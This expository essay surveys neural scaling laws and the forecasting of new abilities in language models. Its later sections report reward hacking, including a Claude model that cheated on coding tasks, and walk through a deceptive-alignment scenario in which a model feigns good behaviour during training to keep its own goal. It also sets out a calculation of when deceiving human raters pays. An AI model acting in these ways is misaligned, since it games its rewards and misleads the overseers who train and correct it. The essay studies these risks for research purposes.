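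Their largest model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. With these constants, the parameter term is 406.4/(7 × 10¹⁰)^0.34, or 0.083, and the data term is 410.7/(1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28, or 0.163. Adding E gives a loss of 1.937. If both the model and the dataset were ten times larger, the two terms would fall to 0.038 and 0.086, and the loss to 1.814. Training takes roughly 6ND arithmetic operations, so this improvement requires a hundred times as much computation. That hundredfold increase halves the part of the loss above E, and another would roughly halve it again.

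Developers use the formula mainly to decide how to divide a fixed budget between a bigger model and more data. In 2020, Kaplan and others had recommended that developers with ten times the budget use 5.5 times the parameters but only 1.8 times the tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that both should grow by a factor of about 3.2. They tested this by training Chinchilla with the same amount of computation as Gopher, an existing DeepMind model that had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla had a quarter of the parameters and scored 67.6% on MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with 60.0% for Gopher.

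The earlier recommendation was wrong partly because Kaplan's group used the same learning rate schedule for small experiments of every length. Developers usually lower the learning rate gradually over a run, which improves the loss. With a single schedule, the shorter runs ended while the learning rate was still high, so their loss was worse than it needed to be. Many of the group's models also had fewer than 100 million parameters. The mistake affected some of the largest models of the time, and their results didn't reveal it because each bigger model was still better than the last.

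A scaling law describes one way of training, including whatever is inefficient about it. *DataDecide* (2025), a study of how developers choose training data, raises a related problem. Researchers often justify a choice made at small scale by pointing to a large model that turned out well, but this doesn't show how well the rejected option would have done. Hoffmann and colleagues did compare both options, at about a six-hundredth of Chinchilla's training compute. They trained one model of the size that Kaplan's law recommended and one of the size that their own law recommended, and the second finished with the lower loss.

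### How firm are the constants?

The formula has proved more reliable than its constants. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues recovered 240 of the original results from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart and refitted the formula, obtaining E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, a = 0.348 and b = 0.366. The original fitting program had stopped before it reached the best values. Hoffmann and colleagues had also rounded b from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset of 100 billion tokens.

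Because of these errors, the original constants imply that a model with Chinchilla's compute budget should have about 70 training tokens per parameter. Chinchilla had 20, which Hoffmann and colleagues had reached by two other methods, and the new constants also give about 20. The original paper also stated one derived exponent to within 0.001. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that this precision would have required about 600,000 training runs.

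The two sets of constants give similar losses near the experiments and drift apart beyond them:

| Model and data | Computation | Original constants | Refitted constants | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 1 | 1.937 | 1.974 | 0.037 |
| Both 10 times larger | 100 | 1.814 | 1.886 | 0.072 |
| Both 1,000 times larger | 1,000,000 | 1.722 | 1.831 | 0.109 |

In the last row, nearly all of the loss is E, the constant that is hardest to estimate from small models because their losses are all well above it. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) shows more generally that uncertainty about the exponent widens a forecast's range steadily with each tenfold step beyond the data, and that having to estimate E widens it further.

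The choice of experiments matters as much as the fitting. Suppose a researcher always uses 20 tokens per parameter. Then D = 20N, both terms of the formula depend on N alone, and the researcher cannot tell from the data how much of the improvement comes from size and how much from data. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) reports that, for models trained on Wikipedia, the fitted value of A was about 4.3 million when parameters and tokens grew in proportion, and 239 when they varied separately. Constants fitted at a single ratio may still describe models with that ratio, but they are useless for choosing a different one. This matters because developers now depart a long way from 20 tokens per parameter. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Meta trained the smallest Llama 3 model on about 1,875 tokens per parameter.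 A small model trained for longer costs more to train than the model the formula recommends for the same loss, but it is cheaper to run.

Another common method is to train models of several sizes on the same compute budget, fit a parabola to their losses, and take its lowest point as the best size. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) finds that this gives systematically biased answers, because a parabola is symmetrical while the true curve is symmetrical only if the exponents a and b are equal. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of scaling-law research, reports that many groups publish neither their models nor their code, so others cannot find out why two scaling laws disagree.

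### How far do the forecasts reach?

Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their formula to models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, trained on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) used 245 of their runs to test how well small models predict large ones. When fitted only to models of up to 4 billion parameters, a law predicted the losses of the larger models with an average error of 1.34%, compared with 0.79% for a formula that allows the trend to bend. Hoffmann and colleagues had also seen signs of a bend, as projections from their smallest models differed from projections from their larger ones. They warned that they might still be overestimating the best model size for very large compute budgets.

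Those tests used runs that had already finished, so a researcher could in principle keep adjusting the formula until it worked. A forecast published in advance is more convincing. Marin, an open project that trains language models, made one for its Delphi series. The largest Delphi model has 25 billion parameters and was trained on 600 billion tokens, using 10²³ operations. According to Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the documentation for a smaller model in the series, the forecast came within 0.2% of the largest model's final loss and used 300 times less computation than training that model.

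Similar laws work outside language. In *Predict before you train* (2026), physicists trained models on a billion jets, the sprays of particles from high-energy collisions. They fitted a law to runs of up to 3 × 10¹⁸ operations and then trained five larger models, the largest with 113 times as much computation. The law's predictions for these five models were off by 0.26% on average and 0.66% at worst.

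These percentages make the forecasts look slightly more accurate than they are, because most of the loss is the floor, E, which no amount of training removes. By Hoffmann and colleagues' constants, lowering Chinchilla's loss by 1% would take about 70% more computation, and lowering it by 0.2% would take about 11% more. SwiGLU's advantage over the ordinary Transformer in Shazeer's long runs was only 2.4%. A forecast with an error of 1% is therefore accurate enough to plan a budget and to notice that a large run has gone wrong, but may not be accurate enough to choose between two similar designs.

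Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue in *Small-Scale Experiments* that poor choices of hyperparameters explain why many researchers found models with fewer than about 100 million parameters too erratic to use. They fitted laws to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters and checked the laws against models with up to 268 million. When they tried only 4 combinations of hyperparameters at each size and kept the best, no law was visible. With 64 combinations, a law was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate.

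Small models need this much searching because so few combinations suit them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random combinations came within a small fixed distance of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. The searching is practical because one run with a billion parameters takes as much compute as 65,536 runs with 4 million. But it doesn't solve the problem of predicting far beyond the sizes tested. When Lourie and colleagues fitted separate laws to separate samples of 128 runs at each size, the curves agreed near the data but leveled off at very different losses.

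Nobody can yet calculate the exponents for a large modern model without training smaller ones first. Simon and colleagues list several candidate explanations, most of which trace the exponents to patterns in the data, but none predicts them reliably in realistic settings. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, have made a start with the case in which data is the only limit. They measure two properties of a text:

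- The statistical connection between two words weakens as the distance n between them grows, in proportion to n^(−β).
- Each additional word of context makes the next word easier to predict, but by less and less. The remaining benefit of a longer context shrinks in proportion to n^(−γ).

With P tokens of training text, random noise in the word statistics is about P^(−1/2), and a model can't learn a connection weaker than the noise. The longest distance it can use therefore grows as P^(1/(2β)). Substituting that distance into the second rule gives a loss that approaches its floor as P^(−γ/(2β)). This exponent closely matched the results for small models trained on children's stories and on Wikipedia articles. However, Cagnetta and colleagues have to train models to measure γ. Their derivation also assumes that a model quickly learns everything within its usable distance, which isn't true of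 some kinds of network, and it doesn't cover the more common case in which the number of parameters also limits performance.

### Copying settings from small models to large ones

To reach the loss predicted for a large run, developers also have to choose a good learning rate and other hyperparameters, and they can't afford to train a huge model hundreds of times to find them. The best learning rate for a small model is often wrong for a large one. In *Tensor Programs V* (2022), Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues trained a simple image classifier at different widths (the number of units in each layer). The best learning rate changed by about a factor of ten between widths of 256 and 8,192. At the largest width, the best learning rate for the smallest network gave very bad results or made training break down.

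The same learning rate changes a wide network much more than a narrow one. Each unit adds up signals from n units in the previous layer. Before training, the parameters are random, so positive and negative contributions largely cancel, and their sum grows only as √n. Standard settings make the initial parameters small enough to offset this growth. But a training step pushes the parameters in a coordinated direction, so the resulting changes add up in proportion to n.

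The paper illustrates this with a tiny network, f(x) = VᵀUx, where U and V are lists of n parameters. Under standard settings, the entries of U start with a typical size of 1 and those of V with a typical size of 1/√n. One training step adds θU to V and θV to U, where θ is a number that depends on the error. The new output is

f(x) = (VᵀU + θUᵀU + θVᵀV + θ²UᵀV)x

UᵀU is a sum of n squares, each about 1, so it is about n. One step changes the output by about 256θ at width 256 and by about 8,192θ at width 8,192. Lowering the learning rate everywhere would stop the output from growing too large, but would also slow down parts of the network that were already learning slowly. In a wide Transformer, the parameters that represent individual words would hardly learn at all.

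The maximal update parameterisation, or μP, solves this by giving each layer its own rule for how initial values and learning rates change with width. In the tiny network, the entries of V now start at about 1/n, V's learning rate is divided by n and U's is multiplied by n. The troublesome term becomes θUᵀU/n and the term θVᵀV becomes θnVᵀV, both of which are about θ whatever the width. Every layer then learns at a rate that does not depend on width. The best overall learning rate stays nearly constant, so a developer can find it on a narrow model and use it on a wide one.

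Yang, Hu and colleagues searched for hyperparameters on a model with 40 million parameters, then used them to train a version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, with 6.7 billion parameters. The search took 7% as much compute as the main run. The large model reached a loss of 1.98, compared with 2.03 for a rerun with OpenAI's original hyperparameters. Across the benchmarks, it did about as well as the original GPT-3 model with 13 billion parameters, though it did worse than the rerun on one version of a word-prediction test.

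The new model and the rerun differed in more than their hyperparameters. The rerun used a different method for representing word positions, because of a mistake that the team found only afterwards. The new model also kept breaking down in training until the team switched to higher-precision arithmetic, which the rerun did not use. Some of the improvement may be due to these differences, but the result still shows that hyperparameters from a model 168 times smaller can train a large one well. In a more direct comparison in the same paper, using the older language model BERT, copying hyperparameters under standard settings made training break down, while copying them under μP gave a lower loss than the published hyperparameters.

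The theory behind the method covers only width; the paper relies on experiments for depth (the number of layers), batch size and length of training. In those experiments, the small model had to be at least 256 units wide and 4 layers deep and train for about 5,000 steps. Settings that prevent a model from memorising its training data, such as dropout, do not carry over, because their best values depend on the sizes of both the dataset and the model. Simon and colleagues add that the theory describes networks of unlimited width and doesn't fully explain why the method works so well at ordinary widths.

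Later work has extended the rules to deeper networks. For Delphi, Marin uses a descendant of μP that also corrects for the length of the run by multiplying the learning rate by (T₀/T)^0.3, where T is the number of training tokens and T₀ is 2.5 billion. For the largest model, trained on 600 billion tokens, this cuts the learning rate to about a fifth. Lourie and colleagues found that large models tolerate a wider range of hyperparameters, which may explain why several such rules work reasonably well, but a developer still needs to know roughly where the good range has moved.

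### Gains that shrink and gains that grow

Researchers run most small experiments to compare designs, and a forecast for one design does not show which of two will be better at scale. That depends on how their scaling laws differ. Some improvements save the same fraction of computation at every size. Others change the exponent, so their advantage grows or shrinks with scale. Suppose one design's excess loss falls as C^(−0.05), where C is computation, and another's falls as C^(−0.06) but is 5% higher in a small test. The second design catches up only at about 130 times the computation used in that test.

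The advantage of a new optimiser, the rule that turns the slope of the loss into a training step, can shrink as models grow. Inventors of new optimisers had reported training language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as with AdamW, the usual choice. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared ten optimisers, each carefully tuned, on models with 100 million to 1.2 billion parameters. The best of the new ones, including Muon and SOAP, were 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on the smallest models but only 1.1 times as fast on the largest. Part of the advantage reported earlier had come from comparing well-tuned new optimisers with a badly tuned AdamW. Comparisons made partway through a run could also mislead, because the ranking sometimes reversed when the learning rate came down at the end.

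That study shows that an optimiser's speed-up can change with model size. It covers only a twelvefold range of sizes, so it does not show that the advantage disappears in a model with a trillion parameters.

Small experiments can also miss improvements that matter greatly at scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tried to account for an estimate that better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. When they removed the main innovations one at a time from small models, they could explain less than a factor of 10. They estimated that other innovations added less than another factor of 10. Most of the rest came from changes whose benefit grows with computation, mainly the switch to Transformers from LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one word at a time. Counting these changes at the scale of the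 largest models brought the total to a factor of 6,930. That total relies on extending fitted curves a long way, but it is plausible that tests on small models alone would have badly underestimated the Transformer.

Most published changes to the Transformer fail because they never produced a real gain, as the retests by Narang and others showed. Lourie and colleagues studied a change that does have a real effect, moving the normalisation layers, which keep the numbers inside the network at a manageable size. The original design put these layers after each main block. Researchers moved them in front in 2018, a study in 2019 favoured the old position for one important kind of translation, and the question was settled only in 2020, with help from a theoretical analysis. Lourie and colleagues tried to reach the answer from small models alone, with hundreds of runs at 4 million and 34 million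 parameters and a check at 134 million.

The new position did better throughout the range Lourie and colleagues tested and was much easier to tune. When they extended the curves, the old position eventually did better, at sizes beyond any they tested, if each design had its own floor, but the new position stayed ahead if both had the same floor. They chose the new position because it was easier to tune and scaled better where they had data. They already knew which answer the field had reached, so their result shows that small experiments can support the right choice, but not how often they would do so for a new question.

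### Reinforcement learning

The laws so far describe pretraining, but developers now also spend heavily on reinforcement learning. There the usual score is the share of problems that a model solves, which can't exceed 100%, so a formula without a ceiling won't do. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (R_max − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^k)

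R(C) is the share of test problems the model solves after computation C. R₀ is the share at the start, R_max is the ceiling, C_mid is the computation needed for half the total gain, and k describes how steep the curve is. For example, if a model starts at 20% with a ceiling of 60% and k is 1, it will solve 40% of the problems at C_mid, 52% at four times C_mid and 56% at nine times C_mid.

The study used more than 400,000 GPU hours in total. Its longest run trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 GPU hours, and a curve fitted to the first half predicted the second half well. For a larger model, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU hours stayed accurate up to 45,000. These forecasts extend to two or three times the compute used to fit them, compared with 100 to 300 times for the best pretraining forecasts. They are also an easier kind of forecast, because they predict the later part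 of a run from the earlier part of the same run.

The curve is most useful for distinguishing changes that raise the model's ceiling from changes that help the model approach it faster. Many choices, such as how to average the loss over a batch of answers, mainly affected speed, but a few changed the ceiling. For example, doing the last step of the network's calculation in higher precision raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. A method can learn faster at first but have a lower ceiling, so a short trial may make the worse method look better. Fitting the curve helps only if the trial lasts long enough for the curve to start levelling off.

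### What makes a quantity predictable

The successful forecasts are all of averages. The loss averages a model's errors over an enormous number of predictions, so improvements on some tend to offset declines on others. Simon and colleagues observe that the quantities in deep learning that obey simple laws are mostly averages or totals, though most averages obey no known law. Narrower measures are more erratic. For example, Chinchilla beat Gopher by 7.6 percentage points on MMLU as a whole, but did worse in 4 of the 57 subjects.

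Each forecast also covers only one family of models. Every Delphi model has the same architecture, training data mixture and rule for setting hyperparameters. Nguyen points out that predictions in deep learning usually hold only between closely related settings, whereas the law of gravity that describes a falling stone also describes the orbit of the Moon. Researchers can predict little about a successor to the Transformer from a scaling law for Transformers until someone trains small versions of the successor.

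The recipe also has to stay the same, but scaling up can force it to change. Hoffmann and colleagues trained their models without repeating any text. They estimate that a model with 10 trillion parameters should be trained on 216 trillion tokens, and a developer who runs out of new text must repeat text or generate more. The formula cannot describe the harm from too much repetition, since it always predicts that a bigger model will do better for a given number of training tokens, D. Changing the data also breaks the link between loss and usefulness. Lourie and colleagues can treat loss as a measure of general ability only because models trained on the same data tend to have similar abilities when they have the same loss. They consider their method unsuitable for choosing between datasets, which is one of the main reasons developers run small experiments.

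Even a perfect forecast of a model's loss leaves out much of what people want to know about the model. Hoffmann and colleagues had Chinchilla and Gopher each write 25,000 passages without a prompt and scored them automatically for toxic language from 0 to 1. Chinchilla was clearly better at predicting text, but the average scores were almost the same, 0.087 for Chinchilla and 0.081 for Gopher.

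## Can new abilities and failures be foreseen before they appear?

Developers cannot tell from a forecast of a large model's loss whether the model will be able to write working software or whether it will mislead its users.

### Trends that break and findings that last

Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has argued that trends in AI will mislead people, but also that experiments on present systems can teach them a lot about future ones. He makes the first claim in *Future ML systems will be qualitatively different* (2022), borrowing the slogan "More Is Different" from the physicist Philip Anderson. For example, a little uranium does nothing special, but enough of it packed closely together starts a nuclear reaction. Steinhardt uses "emergence" for any qualitative change that results from a change in amount.

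One of Steinhardt's examples from machine learning is grokking. After about 1,000 steps, a network learning certain mathematical puzzles gets every training example right but almost every new example wrong. Its performance on new examples starts to improve after about 100,000 steps and is nearly perfect by a million. Someone who stopped watching at 50,000 steps would have concluded that the network could only memorise. Steinhardt dates four emergent changes in the field to around 1995, 2015, 2020 and 2021, and infers that trends will break more and more often. Four cases are weak evidence for this, and he admits that recent surprises are easier to remember.

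Steinhardt also holds that empirical findings generalise surprisingly far. In 2013 researchers discovered adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly so that a network misreads them. Nine years later, as far as he knew, they still affected every neural network, although architectures and training methods had changed greatly. The two claims are compatible because a score can jump while the mechanism behind an older finding stays in place. Researchers still have to work out which generalisation is right and what might stop it from holding.

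Deep learning is too young to offer many tests of this, so Steinhardt uses examples from biology. The phage group, who helped found molecular biology, chose to study viruses that infect bacteria, although some biologists doubted that anything so simple could help explain complex organisms. The group discovered restriction enzymes, among other things, which made genetic engineering possible. Jacques Monod later used the bacterium *E. coli* to work out how genes regulate one another, and most of what he found also holds for humans.

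Steinhardt concedes that shared ancestry makes such findings more likely to carry over in biology. A commenter raised a harder objection. The phage group already knew much about humans, so they could look in simple organisms for mechanisms that humans share. Aliens with a quite different biology who had never seen a human, and who studied *E. coli* to learn about the intelligent beings on Earth, might conclude that these beings reproduce by splitting in two and navigate by following chemical gradients. Every measurement would be correct, but the aliens could not tell which ones apply to humans. Unlike the aliens, AI researchers can check a finding on a somewhat stronger system before relying on it, at least until they reach systems too dangerous to test.

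### Thought experiments as a third anchor

Steinhardt describes two ways of thinking about AI risk. The engineering approach starts from the failures of existing systems and expects some of them to get worse. The philosophy approach starts from the limiting case of a very advanced system and is willing to use thought experiments, such as Nick Bostrom's AI that turns the planet into paperclip factories because someone asked it to make paperclips. Engineers tend to find this ungrounded, while philosophers think most engineering work has little to do with long-term safety. An engineer would treat the mistakes of self-driving cars as a central problem, while a philosopher might expect more data to fix them.

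*Thought experiments provide a third anchor* (2022) treats the dispute as a choice of anchors, meaning familiar things to compare future systems with. Present AI is the obvious anchor, but it leaves out abilities that have not yet emerged. Comparison with humans suggests what machines may learn to do, such as planning over months, but it also tempts people to assume that machines will be like humans in other ways. Steinhardt's third anchor is an imaginary perfect optimiser, a system that always takes the best action for reaching some goal. It ignores most of what researchers know about neural networks and gets details wrong, but it is useful because its errors differ from those of the other two anchors.

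In *Anchor Weights for ML*, Steinhardt gave a weight of 4 to present AI, 3 to complex systems such as ecosystems and organisations, 2 to thought experiments and 0.3 to humans. Thought experiments receive about a fifth of the total weight, counting the smaller weights he gave to several other anchors.

### The dispute over sudden abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. On one arithmetic test, the smaller versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero, and the version with 13 billion parameters jumped to well above chance. Google's LaMDA models did not reach that level until 68 billion parameters, so the threshold does not depend on the task alone.

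Flat scores can also lead experts to the wrong explanation. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected that the cause was its architecture or its training task. Google later got above-chance results from PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters, without making the changes GPT-3's developers had suggested.

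*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) attributes most of the reported jumps in ability to how researchers score the tests. Many tests give credit only for an answer that is entirely right. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and the steps are independent, it gets all n steps right with probability pⁿ. At 50% accuracy per step, a model gets 0.1% of ten-step answers right, and would usually score zero on a test of 100 questions. At 90% per step it gets 35% right, and at 99% it gets 90% right. So as p improves steadily, the test score stays near zero and then rises sharply.

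Schaeffer and his co-authors tested this explanation on GPT-3 models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. The jump disappeared when they measured how far each answer was from the correct string of digits. When they kept the all-or-nothing score but used many more questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. On BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, over 92% of previously reported emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing. Schaeffer's team could also make abilities seem to emerge in image models by choosing a strict enough score.

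This accounts for many sharp curves, but the jumps still matter in practice. Someone who needs a correct ten-step answer has little use for one with seven correct steps. Developers also can't use the explanation to forecast a jump unless they know how p changes with scale. Wei and colleagues had already noticed that the loss on six BIG-Bench tasks improved in small models whose scores stayed flat, but this improvement did not let them predict when the scores would rise.

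Some sudden improvements still appear when the scoring rule is changed. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) replaced right-or-wrong marks on MMLU with the probability a model gave the correct answer, and performance still began to improve only once the pretraining loss had fallen below a certain value. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes in several continuous measures at once, including word length and vocabulary. Some tasks also require a minimum model size. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a Transformer can solve at a given difficulty only if it has enough layers.

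Chance also affects whether and when a model learns an ability. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) compared ten training runs at each size of Pythia, a family of open models, with a different random starting point for each run. Some of the smaller models never learned a simple repetition task, while all ten learned it at both 160 million and 410 million parameters. Larger models learned it earlier on average, but the timing varied from run to run. A developer who trains only one model of each size could easily mistake an unlucky run for evidence that the ability requires a larger model.

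### Forecasting scores

"Downstream" tasks are the tasks people want a model to do. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 of them from an earlier study and found that scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18, or 39%. On the others, scores fell with scale, rose and fell, jumped, or showed no usable trend.

The trends also depended on details of the experiment. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions, scores followed a clean scaling law in one study but rose and fell in another, which used fewer answer choices. Measuring the loss on different text could reverse which of two training datasets looked better. The figure of 39% comes from one collection of models and tasks, and Lourie and his co-authors expect that better techniques may raise it. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*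 (2026) cites findings that accuracy often follows a simple power law in computation when developers hold the training recipe fixed. Models with similar pretraining budgets can still differ widely after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concluded that researchers could not yet tell whether new methods would make sudden abilities easier to forecast. Work later that year gives some grounds for optimism. Models that score close to zero leave a forecaster with no trend to extend, so van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, made the questions easier. They showed models part of a worked solution, either its opening or a copy with some of the words hidden, and found that scores rose smoothly with the amount of help. Above a floor, one S-shaped curve describes the effects of both help and scale:

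score = m + (M − m) / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = β₁C + β₂H + β₃

C is the logarithm of the training computation, H is the amount of help, and m and M are the curve's lower and upper limits. Researchers fit m, M and the three βs to the data. Because C and H enter only through a sum, a given increase in H has the same effect as multiplying the computation by a fixed factor. If raising H by 0.1 improves scores as much as using ten times the computation, a small model with H = 0.3 scores about as well as an unaided model trained with a thousand times the computation. To make a forecast, researchers fit the curve to small models at every level of help, then set H to zero and C to its value for the large run.

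The method did well on Marin's Delphi series and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Unaided Delphi models trained with fewer than 10²² operations solved at most about 2% of the problems. In this test, a second model that had seen the solution helped the small model by influencing its choice of each word. Using models trained with up to 10²⁰ operations, van Adrichem and colleagues predicted the 10²³-operation model's score of 25.9% to within 3 percentage points. An ordinary scaling law fitted to the same models gave a prediction 13 points too low. Across several model families and harder tests, hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

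These were forecasts of models that already existed, and only Delphi was a series trained on one recipe to study scale. Accuracy also depended on repeating the small runs. The average error on Delphi was 3.3 points when most sizes had several runs, compared with 10.2 when each size had only its original run.

Expert solutions can help forecast a model's performance even if the model never attempts the problems. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) had models read solutions and recorded, among other things, how highly each model ranked the expert's next word. They combined 80 such measures to rank 18 models on hard reasoning tests. The correlation with the true ranking averaged 0.81, where 1 would be perfect, compared with 0.36 for a ranking by loss on ordinary web text. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a network on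 the records of earlier models to predict how scores will develop, instead of using a fixed formula. The network's average error on 66 tasks was 1.99%, versus 3.56% for a standard curve.

In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) predicted the point in training at which small Transformers would acquire induction, the ability to continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. He trained 30 models with identical settings and watched for a component that looks back at the previous token. The forecast was possible only because earlier research had shown that models need this component for induction. Runs that formed the component earlier also acquired induction earlier, with a rank correlation of 0.977. The component typically gave 975 steps of warning, or about 15% of training.

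The other methods have a similar limit. Someone must first name an ability and find a way to test it, and most of the methods also require a supply of correct solutions. They can help a company that is worried about a model's skill at hacking, but they won't reveal a danger that nobody has thought of.

### Trends that reverse

Performance can also get worse as models grow. The Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest that began in 2022, offered money for tasks on which larger models do worse, and its organisers gave awards to eleven. In one, a model has to finish a famous saying with an unusual word. Larger models have memorised the saying better and are more likely to give the usual ending.

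Jason Wei and others at Google then tried the eleven tasks on PaLM, which was trained with about five times as much computation as the largest models in the contest. Scores kept falling with model size on four tasks, but on six they fell and then rose again. The researchers suggested that these six tasks each contain an easier task that acts as a distraction. Small models can do neither task, medium-sized models do the easier one, and only the largest do the intended one.

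A technique's effect can reverse with scale in the same way. In results that Wei and colleagues collected, asking a model to reason step by step beat asking for the answer directly only in models with about 100 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on instructions made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks, but improved much larger ones. Other researchers soon got the same benefit from smaller models of a different design, so the size at which a technique starts to help depends on the model's design. A team following Hugging Face's rule of thumb, that it can safely reject a change that hurts at small scale, would have rejected both techniques.

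### What armchair reasoning has foreseen

In *Emergent Deception and Emergent Optimization* (early 2023), Steinhardt offered two principles for predicting what will emerge. First, an ability that would lower the training loss is likely to appear eventually, even if present models show little of it. Second, as models grow, complicated strategies tend to replace simple ones, as step-by-step reasoning replaced direct answers. Both principles fit many past cases, though explaining a known result is much easier than predicting a new one. Steinhardt also thought it more than 50% likely that deception and long-range planning would both lead future models to reward hacking, which means earning high reward in ways their developers did not intend.

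Reward hacking is probably the best example of an AI failure that people predicted by reasoning alone. A perfect optimiser would take any route to its reward, including routes its designers had overlooked. Trends in scores would not have revealed the problem, because reward hacking raises scores. Models now do it in ordinary use, including a Claude model that regularly cheated on coding tasks. But Steinhardt's forecast did not rest on reasoning alone, because by 2023 he could cite experiments in which more capable agents exploited flawed rewards more often, including one that found a smooth scaling law for the effect.

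Other predictions came true only in part. Steinhardt expected models trained on human ratings to adapt their answers to the user's beliefs. Larger models did repeat users' opinions more often, but so did models never trained on ratings, and he could not fully explain why. The perfect-optimiser anchor also suggests that a system trained to imitate human writing will repeat human misconceptions. GPT-3 models of every size failed to beat chance on TruthfulQA, a set of questions chosen to elicit such misconceptions, but the largest Gopher model did more than 20% better than chance.

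Deceptive alignment is a more alarming prediction, which goes back to Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. Steinhardt works through a version of it in *ML Systems Will Have Weird Failure Modes*:

1. A model has a goal of its own that differs from the reward its developers chose. It cares about the long term and understands that it is in training.
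2. If it acts on its own goal during training, it earns a lower reward and training changes it.
3. If it does what the developers reward, training leaves its goal alone, and it can pursue that goal after release.
4. The model therefore behaves well throughout training and changes its behaviour afterwards.

Steinhardt first thought the story was crazy. He then noticed that he disbelieved it because the model would have to plan and to understand its own training, which the models of 2022 did badly but later ones might do well. He still doubts the story as written, because most agents, including humans, don't maximise a single explicit goal, and because a model would probably learn what its developers want before it could make such long plans. But he expects something similar to happen, with many details different. Nobody has caught a released model carrying out the whole plan, though a model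 that did it well would be hard to catch.

Some predictions made by reasoning alone have been less accurate. Early thought experiments involved a single AI far more powerful than any other technology, but several companies now have models of similar ability. Steinhardt reasoned that deceptive alignment might eventually make larger models less reliable in unfamiliar situations, but acknowledged that the evidence so far suggested the opposite.

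Steinhardt also worked out why serious deception might appear suddenly. Suppose raters give a good honest answer 6 points out of 7, and a deceptive answer 6.5 if they miss the deception and 1 if they catch it. Deception earns a higher average score only if 6.5p + (1 − p) is more than 6, where p is the chance of escaping notice, so p must be above 91%. A model whose chance rose from 90% to 92% would switch from never deceiving to always deceiving. Steinhardt expected a smoother change in practice, since p varies from question to question, but he still thought models might avoid blatant deception until they were very good at it. People have caught some models cheating, so those models clearly started before they were that good. Cheating may have been caught less often in their training than it is by their users. If so, the calculation is sound but doesn't help much in predicting how models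 will behave after release.

A reader of the series objected that all of Steinhardt's evidence for sudden changes came from experiments, and asked where the philosophy approach had predicted better. Steinhardt replied that he did not consider it superior, but thought ML researchers should give both approaches roughly equal weight. In his view, they rely on data for about 95% of their predictions. The reader's question is hard to answer without a list of the philosophy approach's predictions that includes the failures, and people remember the successes, such as reward hacking.

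Steinhardt uses Enrico Fermi's first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium in Chicago, as his model for handling a foreseen danger. The pile would do nothing with 56 layers, but a 57th, with nobody controlling the reaction, would have made it consume itself within two hours and kill everyone nearby. Fermi knew where the threshold lay because he understood the physics and took careful measurements, and he had cadmium rods ready to slow the reaction. In 2022 Steinhardt thought AI researchers had neither the theory nor the instruments to do the same. Howe's warning sign is such an instrument for one simple ability in small models, but there is no equivalent for deception.

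## Do alignment methods developed on weak models work on stronger ones?

Researchers can test this by developing a method on weak models and then applying it to stronger ones. So far, fixes for specific kinds of bad behaviour have still worked on models a few times larger, but a training method that did very well on small models gave no measurable benefit on a production model. In other experiments, training on a flawed measure helped at first and then did harm, and overseers usually lost to systems much more capable than themselves.

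### Weak supervisors and strong students

Developers align chatbots partly by training them on human ratings, but a superhuman model might write a million lines of code that no rater could judge. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, devised a version of this problem that they could study with existing models. Working at OpenAI, they put a small model in the place of the human and a large one in the place of the superhuman system:

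1. They fine-tune the small model on correct answers and have it label new examples. This is the weak supervisor.
2. They fine-tune the large model, the student, on those labels, mistakes included.
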